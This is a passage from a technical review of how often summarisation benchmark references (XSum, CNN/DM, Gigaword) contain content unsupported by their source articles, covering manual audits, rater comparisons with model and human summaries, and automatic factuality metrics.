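| Gigaword | Matsumaru and colleagues | 1,000 | Headline not entailed by the sentence | 29.7% | 27–33% |
| Gigaword | Tejaswin and colleagues | 200 | Missing entity or concept, or incomplete | 44.5% | 38–51% |

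The three intervals for XSum do not overlap, so sampling error cannot explain the differences between them. The estimates probably differ because the researchers set different thresholds for what counts as a fault.

*FEQA* (2020), a paper on checking summaries by asking questions about them, gives an example whose source document mentions only "Ms Wood". The reference adds that her first name is Leanne and that she leads the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. This case clearly meets all three thresholds, since the first name and the party are entities missing from the source, most annotators would mark them, and an editor would have to remove them.

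The audits differ in how they treat small unsupported details. Tejaswin and colleagues report the share of XSum references with "key entities or facts" missing from the source document, and they seem to have let lesser details pass. For example, they classed as a paraphrase, and so as clean, a reference about Hyundai deferring car payments for US government workers during "the partial government shutdown". The article describes the shutdown but never calls it partial. Maynez and colleagues would have counted the reference as inconsistent if all three annotators had marked "partial". Tam and colleagues would have judged that it needed an edit if either annotator had noticed the word and the other had then agreed.

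Much of the gap between 77% and 90% is probably due to how many annotators had to agree. Using a majority vote, the *TRUE* collection raised the inconsistent share of all 2,500 summaries in the word-by-word study from 76.6% to 89.8%. If the references followed the same pattern, a majority vote would put them at about 90% too, the figure Tam and colleagues found. Some of the added cases would be annotators' mistakes, however.

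More than half of XSum references seem to contain important information that the source document does not support, and about nine in ten contain at least a small unsupported detail.

For CNN/DM, sampling error may explain much of the gap between 18% and 30%. The two intervals overlap slightly, and the 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. The difference would be just statistically significant if the 30% were exact, but Tam and colleagues give only a rough figure, and at 27% it would no longer be significant. The stricter rule probably contributes too, since it also gave the higher figure for XSum.

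CNN/DM references have several sentences, so an annotator who gives each reference a single verdict may also miss an unsupported sentence among supported ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is common. They found that people's verdicts on whole summaries often matched the average of the models' sentence-by-sentence judgements better than they matched the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful.

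Their evidence for CNN/DM is weak, though. HaluEval labels its references as faithful without anyone having judged them, so those labels cannot show how annotators behave. People did judge system summaries of CNN/DM articles, but there the average matched better for only three of the five models, and the differences were small. All five models rejected a sentence in only 2% of the summaries that people had called faithful.

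Researchers also disagree about leftover web-page text. Tejaswin and colleagues classed a reference ending with "CLICK HERE for all the latest Chelsea news" as inference, so it does not count as noise. Mao and colleagues treated a similar line as noise, and Zhang and colleagues treated one as unsupported. Based on Kryściński and colleagues' count of such leftovers, this choice alone could change a CNN/DM rate by about four percentage points.

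## Checking unsupported statements against outside sources

An annotator who marks a phrase as unsupported has compared it only with the source document. Checking whether the phrase is true requires another source, such as an encyclopedia or a news archive. Researchers have done this for system-generated summaries of XSum articles, but nobody seems to have published the same check for the reference summaries.

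### Web searches on system summaries

After the word-by-word marking, Maynez and colleagues ran a second round to check whether summaries with unsupported content were true. It covered the 1,869 of 2,000 system summaries in which the first round had found such content, but none of the reference summaries. Annotators saw each summary with its source document and could use Wikipedia and Google Search. They were told to mark a summary false if any of it contradicted the document, and true only if they found evidence for all of it. Three annotators judged each summary and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.88 and 0.91.

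All three annotators judged only about one in ten of the BertS2S summaries with extrinsic content to be true, and this was the best result of any system. For PTGen, the figure was about one in 29. Across the four systems, 94% of the summaries with extrinsic content failed this test, which is consistent with the paper's overall figure of over 90%. The paper also gives a figure of over 90% for the unsupported content from BertS2S alone, but its table puts this at about 89%.

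"Erroneous" is too strong a word for these failures, because a summary failed if one of the three annotators did not accept it or if they could not confirm one of its details. The annotators also judged each sentence as a whole, so a sentence with the correct date still failed if it named the wrong politician.

### One name or date at a time

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, checked smaller units, namely entities such as names, places, dates and numbers. They took 800 summaries that BART, one of the best summarisation models of the time, had written of randomly chosen XSum test articles. Software picked out the entities, and the annotators (two of the researchers and three graduate students) added any that it missed.

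For each entity, an annotator first decided whether the source document alone supported it in that context. If not, the annotator searched Wikipedia or Google, and labelled the entity false if the search was inconclusive. One BART summary, for example, mentions "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", but the article calls him only "Mr Juncker". The article therefore supports the surname, while the title and first name are extrinsic but true.

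| Label | Entities | Share | Example from a BART summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source document | 1,921 | 67.7% | Tian Tian, the panda at Edinburgh Zoo |
| Extrinsic and true | 441 | 15.5% | "British", for a musician whose nationality the article omits |
| Extrinsic and false or unconfirmed | 421 | 14.8% | "Waverley cafe", for the siege at the Lindt Cafe in Sydney |
| Intrinsic error | 55 | 1.9% | "Swansea Bay Power Station", where the article says only that a victim came from Swansea |

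About 51% of the extrinsic entities were factual. Cao and colleagues conclude that more than half of all unsupported entities were factual, but they leave out the intrinsic errors. Including those lowers the share to 48%.

This is far more than the one in ten that Maynez and colleagues found, partly because a false name no longer causes a true one beside it to be counted as false, and partly because BART was a stronger model than the 2020 systems. But checking entities misses false statements about events, since a summary can have every name right and still describe something that didn't happen. Both studies also counted unconfirmed content as false, so they may understate how much was true.

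Dates made up 32% of the false or unconfirmed entities but 9% of the true ones. People, places and organisations made up 73% of the true ones. A model can learn who runs the European Commission from other text, but it usually has no way to learn the date of a local accident.

### Are the references true?

Cao and colleagues annotated only BART's output. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) noted that little work had explicitly evaluated unsupported but true content, and suggested using fact-checking methods for it. The references are therefore still only presumed to be true, which is reasonable because journalists who had reported the story wrote them. Tam and colleagues also presume this, but they give no count and describe no outside check.

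An appendix by Cao and colleagues offers some indirect support. They built a classifier that predicts whether an entity is true from the probability a language model assigns to it given only the rest of the summary, and the probability given the source document as well. They ran the classifier on summaries by a BART model trained on XSum pairs. It classed 7,358 entities as true although they did not appear in the source document, and 50.5% of these appeared in the article's reference, compared with 12.7% of the entities it classed as false.

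The BART model had not seen these references, so a detail that it guessed and a journalist also wrote is probably right. But when the classifier labelled a hand-checked entity as extrinsic and true, it was right only 61% of the time. It had also learned from other XSum references, which may have biased it towards details that a BBC journalist would include. The comparison also cannot test details in a reference that the model did not guess.

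A direct check would be difficult for local news. For the assault in Larne that Harary and colleagues discuss, a web search might find only the BBC's own article, which opens with the sentence being checked. Annotators would need an independent report, and under Cao and colleagues' rule, they would count any detail reported only by the BBC as false.

In some cases, though, the source document is itself good evidence of whether a statement is true. One example is the CNN/DM reference that credits Danny Cevallos with a rhetorical question missing from his own opinion piece. Another reference that Zhang and colleagues reviewed says that, according to Zelizer, Hillary Clinton needs to convince voters of her authenticity, but Zelizer's article discusses her strengths and challenges without singling out authenticity in those words. Both statements may be loose paraphrases of the writer's argument.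 If they are not, they are probably false as well as unsupported, because they misreport what the writer said.

### Whether truth is an excuse

Even if every reference were true, the dispute over whether unsupported content is a fault would remain. Maynez and colleagues and Cao and colleagues argue that background knowledge can improve a summary. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Abstractive summaries are in the summariser's own words, and people who write them naturally draw on what they already know.
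2. This knowledge can help the reader. Juncker's title, for example, explains why his speech matters.
3. Unsupported content does much less harm when it is true.
4. Unsupported content is therefore acceptable if it is true and makes the summary better.

The opposing view is that a reader must be able to infer the whole summary from the document. Tam and colleagues adopt this as a definition without arguing for it, and Guo and colleagues defend only the first of these steps:

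1. A summary's content should come from the document that it summarises.
2. Anyone can check a summary against its document, but checking its truth takes outside sources, which may not exist.
3. A system that has only the document may be guessing when it adds anything else.
4. A summary should therefore get no credit for unsupported content, even if it is true.

The background-knowledge argument applies to only some of the information missing from XSum's source documents. Juncker's title was public knowledge before the article appeared, so an informed reader could have supplied it. But the town, the gang and the weapons in the Larne reference are the news itself, and a summariser could not supply them from general knowledge. Nobody has counted how much of the references' extrinsic content is background and how much is news.

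The second step of the document-only argument is weak because annotators comparing a summary with a document still have to decide how much common sense they may use. The third step is also too sweeping, because a model trained on a wide range of text may have learned Juncker's title.

### Two test cases

In the "President Obama" example, both sides would agree that the article does not support the title, but they would disagree about whether that matters.

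If background knowledge is allowed, the phrase is fine as long as the events took place while Obama was in office, which an annotator would have to work out, perhaps from an undated article. Under the document-only rule the phrase is an error, because the name of a country's president is much the same kind of outside knowledge as its capital, which Tam and colleagues ruled out. Few editors would cut the title, yet the rule puts it in the same class of error as an invented politician, so this case favours allowing background knowledge.

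The Peveril Point example is less favourable. Tam and colleagues would reject the words "a cliff", but someone who accepts background knowledge would look the place up and allow them, and they tell most readers more than the name does.

However, a system might write "cliff" only because people who fall from a place called "Point" often fall from cliffs. It would then write the same word about a woman who fell from a sea wall. The summary doesn't show whether the word came from information about the place or from this pattern, so annotators would have to look up every such detail. The document-only rule avoids this by giving no credit for details that are right by chance.

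Whether to check references against outside sources or only against the source document depends on the use. A true detail that is missing from the document can help a reader of the BBC's page, but checking only against the document is the right way to test whether a system could have produced the reference without guessing.

### Where annotators cannot settle support

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, gave a separate label to statements that need outside knowledge. Let D be the source document, E knowledge of the world and s a sentence of the summary, and let D ⊨ s mean that s follows from D. Their main labels are then:

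- Supported: D ⊨ s.
- Contradicting: D ⊨ ¬s, meaning that the document implies that s is false.
- Out-dependent: D ⊭ s, but (E ∪ D) ⊨ s. The sentence follows only when the reader adds outside knowledge.
- Fabricated: s does not contradict D, and does not follow even from E and D together.

They call a sentence ambiguous if it has several readings that would get different labels.

One article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. The summary says that he won the Masters six times. A golf fan would call this supported, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but a reader who doesn't know the custom could not infer it from the article. Similarly, a summary that says "President Obama" would depend on outside knowledge if the article didn't give his title.

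Ding and colleagues count the meanings of words as part of the document, not as outside knowledge. In an example from Harary and colleagues, a summary calls a man a "US Army veteran" although the army ended his enlistment before he began basic training. Under Ding and colleagues' rule, this summary can be rejected without an outside source, because knowing what "veteran" means is enough.

Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries written by language models, and had to cite a reliable web page for each out-dependent sentence. They found 74% of the sentences supported, 15% contradicting or fabricated, 9% out-dependent and under 1% ambiguous. Because these summaries came from models, the figures do not estimate the rate for reference summaries. The out-dependent label also does not separate background from news. Annotators could cite news sites, so the details of the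 Larne attack could get the same label as Obama's title.

Ding and colleagues also reprint four sentences from an earlier benchmark, FaithBench, that they consider mislabelled. The original annotators had disagreed about two of them. For example, one article reports an explosion at a plant in July 2013, and the summary calls it the plant's "last one". Two of the three annotators labelled this "questionable", since the article does not rule out a later explosion.

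In another case, all the annotators accepted a summary that mentioned the 2014 Man Booker Prize, although the article said only that it was the prize's 46th year. To work out the year, a reader has to know when the prize began. This closely resembles the "2016" in the Zac Goldsmith reference, which Maynez and colleagues count as extrinsic. Annotators can therefore agree with one another and still apply a looser rule than another team. These four sentences do not show how common such cases are, because Ding and colleagues chose them because they looked wrong.

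Some inconsistent labels come from oversight rather than ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 summary sentences from two benchmarks, TofuEval and MSumBench, where people had judged each sentence as a whole. A language model split each sentence into claims, about five on average, and their five models judged every claim. For all five models and both benchmarks, people's verdicts again matched the average of these judgements better than they matched the strict rule, which here allows no unsupported claim.

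All five models rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences that people had labelled as supported, and in 9.8% of those in MSumBench. The researchers reviewed ten such sentences from each benchmark and confirmed an error in nine of the 20. One sentence described a genetic disorder as "rare", with no support in the source. Another reported unanimous support for a resolution when the only evidence in the source was "the ayes have it".

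An XSum reference also often makes several claims in one sentence, so an annotator who judges the whole sentence at once could miss a small addition in the same way. The word-by-word method reduces this risk because annotators have to mark particular phrases. But the models were not reliable either, since the review did not confirm the problems they flagged in the other 11 sentences.

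## Raters' scores for references beside other summaries

Audits show how often references contain unsupported details, but not whether other summaries of the same articles contain fewer. Several groups have had raters score references beside model summaries, and some have added summaries that people wrote on request. The summaries written on request are the most useful comparison because they help to show whether human writers generally add unsupported details or whether the problem comes from scraping the references.

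### Crowd ratings on CNN/DM and XSum

In their 2023 study of ten language models, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 articles from the validation set of each dataset. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated each summary. They answered yes or no for faithfulness, meaning factual consistency, and the score is the average of their answers, with yes counting as 1. They rated coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

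The raters also scored Pegasus and BRIO, two systems fine-tuned on the datasets' own references. Instruct Davinci, the best of the language models, was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The scores below are for summaries that Instruct Davinci wrote without seeing any example references.

| Summaries | CNN/DM faithfulness | CNN/DM coherence | CNN/DM relevance | XSum faithfulness | XSum coherence | XSum relevance |
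|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| BRIO | 0.94 | 3.94 | 4.40 | 0.58 | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |

The references scored lower than all three systems in every column. For XSum, 63% of the raters' verdicts on the references were "unfaithful", well below the 76.9% that Maynez and colleagues found under their unanimity rule. The crowd workers were therefore probably more lenient than trained annotators. For CNN/DM, 16% of the verdicts were "unfaithful", close to the 18% of references that Tejaswin and colleagues called noisy.

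Pegasus and BRIO were trained on XSum references but scored about 20 points higher than the references on faithfulness. They may have learned to add unsupported details, though fewer than the journalists did. Instruct Davinci was not trained on them, but its faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77 when the prompt included five XSum references.

The CNN/DM references are less coherent than those in XSum, which fits their origin as separate bullet points. One reference calls a "rare tote" a good investment but does not name the brand, Hermes, until its last sentence. The low relevance score for XSum is more surprising, since its references are the stories' opening sentences, which normally give the main point. Perhaps raters could not recognise the main point when the source document no longer stated it.

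### Expert scores for CNN/DM references

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected ratings of summaries of 100 CNN/DM test articles. Three experts, who had all written about summarisation, scored the references and the output of systems from 2017 to 2019 on a scale from 1 to 5. The references averaged 4.47 for consistency, 3.26 for coherence, 4.79 for fluency and 3.77 for relevance.

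In the results, 14 of the 17 sets of system summaries had higher consistency scores than the references. Summaries that copied the first three sentences of the article scored 4.98, and those from BART, which generates its own sentences, scored 4.94.

An average as high as 4.47 out of 5 can still hide a minority of bad references. The two bad references that Fabbri and colleagues print as examples scored 2.0 and 1.7. If 82% of references scored 5 and the other 18% scored 2, the average would be 4.46, so the 4.47 average is compatible with the audits.

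The experts treated the leftover links and teasers in many references as invented content. The reference that scored 2.0, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ends with two such lines. The reference that scored 1.7 begins with "the incident" but never explains what it was. The researchers also criticise its unreferenced date.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports similar results for overall quality, rated from 1 to 7. CNN/DM references averaged 5.54, compared with 6.23 for the article's first three sentences. Those sentences were about 50% longer than the references, which may have raised their score. But summaries by T5, another fine-tuned system, scored 5.92 at almost exactly the same length as the references.

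The researchers then examined 20 poorly rated references. Thirteen left out a key point, and ten added information that the article did not contain. The researchers blame the use of highlights as references, because journalists often wrote them for readers who had already seen the headline, which CNN/DM does not include. Because the researchers examined only poorly rated references, ten out of 20 cannot serve as a rate for the whole dataset.

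### How far to trust the raters

Fabbri and colleagues also had five crowd workers score every summary that the experts scored. The two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. The crowd workers tended to give a summary similar scores for all four qualities, as if scoring from one overall impression. They gave the "incident" reference 3.4 for consistency, while the experts gave it 1.7.

This is a reason for caution about the crowd ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected. Their workers did separate the qualities, though, giving XSum references poor marks for faithfulness and good ones for coherence. The workers' judgements also roughly agree with the manual audits. A yes-or-no question may be easier to answer consistently than a five-point scale.

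After the first round of scoring in *SummEval*, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowd workers did, at 0.41 against 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they reconsidered disputed scores and could see each other's scores. Some of that rise may have come from experts moving towards their colleagues' scores.

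### Summaries by freelance writers

Zhang and colleagues also hired six freelancers to summarise 50 of the 100 articles from each dataset, with three writers for each article. They chose people with experience of writing blog posts, product descriptions or similar texts, using a trial on five articles. They asked for summaries of about 50 words, written as if for a newsletter updating readers on the news. For XSum, the freelancers received the full article, including the opening sentence that the dataset removes.

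Crowd workers then rated a random 100 of these summaries in the same way as before. The other scores come from the earlier ratings, averaged across the two datasets.

| Summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| References | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |

(A plain average of the references' 0.84 and 0.37 would be 0.61, so the researchers may have used only some of the articles.)

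The gap between 0.93 and 0.64 is strong evidence that the problem comes mainly from scraping. People who set out to summarise an article rarely added unsupported content, even though their summaries were about twice as long as XSum references and so had more chances for mistakes.

For XSum, however, the study changed two things at once. The writers knew they were writing a summary, and they had the sentence that the dataset withholds from systems. The ratings cannot show how much each change contributed. Restoring the full article removed most of the mismatch in Gigaword, so the missing text may account for much of the improvement in XSum too.

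The writers' score of 0.93 is slightly lower than Instruct Davinci's 0.98. The difference could be partly due to chance in a sample of 100. It could also reflect style, since copying long passages leaves fewer chances to misstate something. The passages Instruct Davinci copied from the articles averaged 12.1 words, while the writers' averaged 2.07.

In a separate test, raters saw 100 pairs of summaries, each with one by a freelancer and one by Instruct Davinci, and chose the one they preferred. The two kinds were about the same length. The raters were evenly split as a group, but individuals leaned consistently one way or the other, and agreement between them was 0.07, barely above chance. One rater who had also written summaries for the study preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. Such preferences depend heavily on taste and are weak evidence about factual consistency.

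### Summaries written to strict rules

For *GUMSum*, Liu and Zeldes (2023) went further and told writers to leave out any information that was not in the text, even if they were fairly sure it was true. About 20 researchers and students on a computational linguistics course wrote one-sentence summaries of 213 texts in 12 genres, including news, fiction and video diaries. A teaching assistant and the course instructor checked every summary.

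This example shows the document-only rule applied while writing a summary. The text is an online discussion of a film about Batman and Superman, directed by Zack Snyder. The film is almost certainly *Batman v Superman: Dawn of Justice*, but the title never appears in the discussion, so the summary omits it.

Twelve linguistics students compared the human summaries of 24 of the texts with summaries from three systems. They found few faults in the human summaries, and some of their objections were very strict. One student objected to "she" for a video diarist who had not stated her pronouns, and another to "Washington" without "DC". The two systems trained on XSum made far worse errors, such as describing a short story as a BBC documentary. The human summaries also contained real mistakes. One listed the space shuttle Discovery among those awaiting retirement, although it had already retired.

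*References Matter* (2025) compares human summaries from the same collection with those of newer models. Three master's students rated summaries of 48 texts without knowing who or what had written them. Each text had five human summaries and one from each of four models. The students rated the same four qualities as in *SummEval*, on the same five-point scale.

| Summaries | Consistency (out of 5) |
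|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.61 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.48 |
| People | 4.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 4.33 |
| Llama 3 (3 billion parameters) | 4.14 |

The difference between GPT-4o and the human writers may be due to chance, because there were only 48 summaries per model and scores varied widely between summaries. People who followed the guidelines were about as consistent as two of the leading models of 2024, and probably more consistent than the smallest model.

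The human summaries in *GUMSum* scored 4.48, almost the same as the 4.47 that the CNN/DM references received in *SummEval*, but this does not show that the two sets are equally consistent. Different raters judged different texts, and the *GUMSum* raters may have been stricter, so each score is best compared with others from the same study. In *SummEval*, most systems scored higher than the CNN/DM references, including several that now look primitive. The human summaries in *GUMSum* ranked in the middle of a group of much stronger models.

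*References Matter* also compares the scraped CNN/DM references with crowd workers' summaries of the same 100 articles, ten for each. On measures of shared words, nearly every system's output was closer to the crowd workers' summaries than the scraped references were. The scraped references therefore differ from what people write when asked to summarise, but the difference could come from the choice of content as well as from unsupported statements.

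### Human summaries that were also scraped

In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) reached a much less favourable view of human summaries. Their annotators looked for sentences with unsupported or misrepresented content in summaries by people and by GPT-4, for 50 items in each of five tasks.

| Task | Faulty sentences, human | Faulty sentences, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 13 | 8 |
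| Groups of news articles | 62 | 5 |
| English news into Chinese | 15 | 16 |
| Dialogue | 15 | 5 |
| Computer code | 46 | 9 |

Pu and colleagues concluded that language models already surpass human references and that most conventional research on summarisation methods is no longer necessary. But the "human" summaries in their single-article task were newly scraped references, not summaries written for the study. The researchers collected recent articles from the same sites as CNN/DM, such as the Daily Mail's, to make sure that GPT-4 had not seen them in training, and built the references by the CNN/DM method. The Chinese references are the same English ones, translated with Google Translate and corrected by a graduate student, so the 13 and the 15 are not independent results.

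This makes the study useful evidence about the benchmarks, though not about human ability. The 13 faulty sentences affect at most 13 of the 50 references (26%), which is within the range of the CNN/DM audits. The method evidently still produces unsupported content for articles published years after the original dataset.

Eight of the 13 faults in the single-article references (about 62%) were extrinsic. The other five misrepresented the article. One reference says a woman's death was the second fall from a Disney parking structure in three months, while the article says only that it was the second such incident in "the last several months". A person commissioned to write a summary could make the same mistake, so scraping may not explain every fault.

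### The comparison in 2026

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the idea that models have overtaken people. It compares human references with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, all current in spring 2026. The texts were Chinese novels, research papers, groups of news articles, recorded scientific talks and EU laws. Three raters, who had passed a test against expert judgements, scored each summary without knowing its origin.

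Raters ranked the human summary higher than each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The human references scored higher than all five models on faithfulness, though GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies favoured models partly because raters gave a single overall preference, which rewards fluent writing. That may explain Pu and colleagues' preference results, but not the faithfulness scores in the 2023 crowd study, where raters judged faithfulness separately. The use of scraped references explains those scores better.

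Liu and colleagues also had 81 people write 120 new summaries, 24 for each dataset, without help from AI. The writers followed the same instructions as the models and had up to two hours per summary. On all five datasets, the new summaries beat the models on faithfulness by more than the original references did. For the groups of news articles, the lead rose from 0.32 to 0.38 points on the five-point scale. The researchers suggest that the models' training data included the original references, which would have narrowed the original gap. A simpler possibility is that the new writers had instructions that matched the task. In either case the change is small, and 24 summaries per dataset are too few to measure it precisely.

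When four automatic checkers compared claims only with the source document, the human-written references scored higher than the models' summaries on four of the five datasets. The exception was the research papers, where the references are news stories for a general audience. These scored 0.689, while the models averaged 0.741. The references' score rose when the checkers could also search the web, which suggests that many of the statements the papers didn't support were accurate background.

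The five datasets do not include CNN/DM or XSum (CNNSum consists of Chinese novels), so the 2026 results do not update the scores for those references. Liu and colleagues think many language models have probably seen both older datasets in training, which would make it difficult to repeat the comparison on them.

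## Scoring references with factuality models

The manual audits of XSum each covered at most 500 of its 226,711 references, but a factuality model can score all of them. However, researchers built these models to catch errors in system-generated summaries, and only a few groups have run them on references. The models also work in very different ways, which affects the kinds of unsupported statements they can detect.

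### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives a probability to each of three labels. The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or be neutral, which means that it does neither. To check a summary S, researchers use the source document D as the premise:

score = P(entailment | D, S)

Maynez and colleagues trained a BERT model on a standard set of labelled sentence pairs, then ran it on the references and system summaries for their 500 XSum articles. The last column of the table comes from a question-answering test, described in the next part.

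| Summaries | Entailed | Contradicted | Neutral | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 32.8% | 20.0% | 47.2% | 19.3% |
| PTGen | 38.4% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 20.2% |
| TConvS2S | 29.6% | 33.0% | 37.4% | 19.9% |
| TranS2S | 34.6% | 25.6% | 39.8% | 22.4% |
| BertS2S | 41.8% | 20.4% | 37.8% | 23.0% |

The references have the most neutral labels, as expected of true sentences with a lot of extrinsic content. The classifier labelled 67.2% of them as not entailed, fairly close to the annotators' 76.9%.

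The closeness is partly luck. The classifier labelled 100 of the 500 references as contradicted, but many of those labels are probably mistakes, because a BBC introduction rarely contradicts the rest of its story and the annotators found intrinsic errors in only 7.4% of the references. The classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences but was applied here to whole articles.

Across summaries, the entailment score had a rank correlation of 0.431 with the annotators' faithfulness labels, compared with 0.197 for ROUGE-1 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). These figures probably cover only the systems' summaries, since a reference would get a perfect ROUGE score against itself.

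*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) introduced FactCC, which checks each summary sentence against the whole document. Checking against one document sentence at a time fails when a fact is spread over several sentences, or when the document says "he" and gives the name elsewhere.

SummaC, by contrast, splits both texts into sentences. For a summary of n sentences, it finds the document sentence that best supports each one and averages the results:

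SummaC = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ P(document sentence j entails summary sentence i)

An XSum reference has one sentence, so its SummaC score is the highest entailment probability it gets from any single document sentence. A reference that combines facts from three paragraphs can therefore get a low score even when the document supports all of it.

### Question answering

The idea behind question-answering models is that a summary and its source document should give the same answers to the same questions. As *TRUE* describes the method, it has three steps:

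1. A program picks phrases in the summary, such as names, and writes a question that each phrase answers.
2. A second program answers each question from the source document, or finds no answer there.
3. A comparison of the two answers gives each question a score, and the summary's score combines them all.

Maynez and colleagues generated 820 questions from the references and between 708 and 731 from each system's summaries. Of the questions from the references, 19.3% were answered correctly from the source documents. This is weak evidence that about four-fifths of what the references state has no support, because the systems scored almost the same and the correlation with the annotators' labels was only 0.044.

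Maynez and colleagues suggest that errors built up from step to step. The question generator was trained on human-written text and did badly on system summaries. A false summary also produces questions with false assumptions, and the question-answering model may still give the expected answer. For example, PTGen wrote that Leeds United had come from 2-0 down to beat Huddersfield in the first round of the EFL Cup, and annotators marked part of this as unsupported. The summary still passed because the question asked which team Leeds had beaten in the first round, and the answer found in the article was "Huddersfield town".

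The 19.3% is therefore not a usable estimate of anything. Later question-answering models, with much larger networks, do better.

### Names that the source document lacks

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, proposed a simpler test. Software finds the named entities in a summary, such as people, places and organisations, and counts how many also occur in the source document:

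precision-source = names found in the source document ÷ names in the summary

A factuality model was used to score the references of three datasets. The results given here are for the training sets, and those for the validation and test sets differ by at most half a point.

| Dataset | Names per reference | Names found in the source document | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 2.08 | 1.64 | 79.0% |
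| Newsroom | 2.08 | 1.88 | 90.6% |
| CNN/DM | 4.36 | 4.21 | 96.5% |

About one in five names in the XSum references is missing from the source document, compared with about one in 29 in CNN/DM. This is some of the clearest automatic evidence about references, because anyone can check whether a name is missing by searching the text.

The software also understates the problem. It accepts a name if any significant part of the name occurs in the document, so "Jean-Claude Juncker" passes when the article says only "Mr Juncker". It ignores dates, times and numbers because people write them in so many ways, so it would miss the "2016" in the Zac Goldsmith reference. In the Mill Road example, it would flag Ashford but not the gang or the bats, which are not names.

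Nan and colleagues then deleted every reference sentence that contained a name missing from the article. An XSum reference has only one sentence, so each deletion removed the whole pair, and the training set shrank from 203,540 pairs to 135,155. So 33.6% of the references contained at least one such name. Maynez and colleagues' annotators found unsupported words in more than twice that share of references.

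In CNN/DM, only 321 pairs were removed entirely, but many references lost a sentence. The average length fell by 0.13 sentences, from 3.90 to 3.77, so at most about 13% of references can have had a sentence with a missing name. The manual audits found problems in 18% to 30% of references, but they also counted missing concepts.

A summary can take a name from the article and still use it wrongly. In *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation* (2023), Akani, Favre and colleagues had three annotators check 290 names and quantities in BART's summaries of CNN/DM articles. They found that 10% of those that occurred in the article were used in the wrong context, and that 29% of those that did not occur there were still fair inferences, such as "USA" from a mention of New York. Journalists probably misuse names less often than BART did, so names used in the wrong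 context should matter less for references.

### BERTScore, BARTScore and DAE

Guo and colleagues used three factuality models, which they chose because each works differently.

BERTScore turns every word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, and measures how similar two lists are. Researchers usually compare a summary with the reference. Guo and colleagues compared it with the article, taking for each of the n words in the summary the most similar word anywhere in the article:

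BERTScore precision = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ similarity(summary word i, article word j)

Copied text scores close to the maximum because each word matches itself in the source document. But each word is matched separately, so a false sentence can also score well. In the Mill Road example, "Two men were taken to a hospital on Mill Road" is an intrinsic error, but every word in it has an excellent match in the source.

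BARTScore starts from the idea that a good summary is one that a summarisation model could easily have written. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, feed the article to BART and read off the probability that it gives to each word of the summary, given the words before it. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) sets out the score as an average:

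BARTScore = (1/N) × Σ log P(wₜ | earlier words, D)

N is the number of words (strictly, tokens) in the summary. The score is always negative, and closer to zero is better. For example, if a summary has ten words and BART gives each a probability of 0.5, the score is −0.69. If one word's probability drops to 0.001 because the article never mentions it, the score falls to −1.31.

BARTScore measures how predictable a summary's words are given the article, and a word can be predictable without being supported. An accurate but unusual paraphrase therefore lowers the score more than a predictable guess, which hardly affects it.

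The formula is also the training loss from See and colleagues with the sign reversed, so fine-tuning a model on reference summaries raises their scores whether or not the articles support them. The version of BARTScore that Yuan and colleagues found best for checking consistency uses a BART model fine-tuned on CNN/DM. A high BARTScore for a CNN/DM reference therefore partly reflects the model's training.

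Dependency arc entailment, or DAE, breaks a summary into smaller pieces. A dependency arc is a grammatical link between two words, such as the link between a verb and its subject. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, trained a classifier to estimate, for each arc, the probability that the source text supports the relationship it expresses. The summary's score is the average over its arcs:

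DAE = (1/number of arcs) × Σ P(arc is supported | D, S)

In the Mill Road reference, the arc between "two" and "men" is supported, but the arcs linking "attacked" to "Ashford", "attacked" to "gang" and "armed" to "bats" are not, so the average should be low.

Goyal and Durrett define a summary as inconsistent if it has even one unsupported arc. However, they averaged the arc scores because using the lowest score gave very unstable results. As a result, a long sentence with one unsupported detail gets nearly the same score as a sentence with none.

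### Testing the models against people's labels

All these models share a basic difficulty with references because researchers tested them mostly on systems' mistakes. Guo and colleagues validated their three models on FRANK, which contains no references, only 2,250 system summaries (1,250 from CNN/DM and 1,000 from XSum) that people had annotated for errors.

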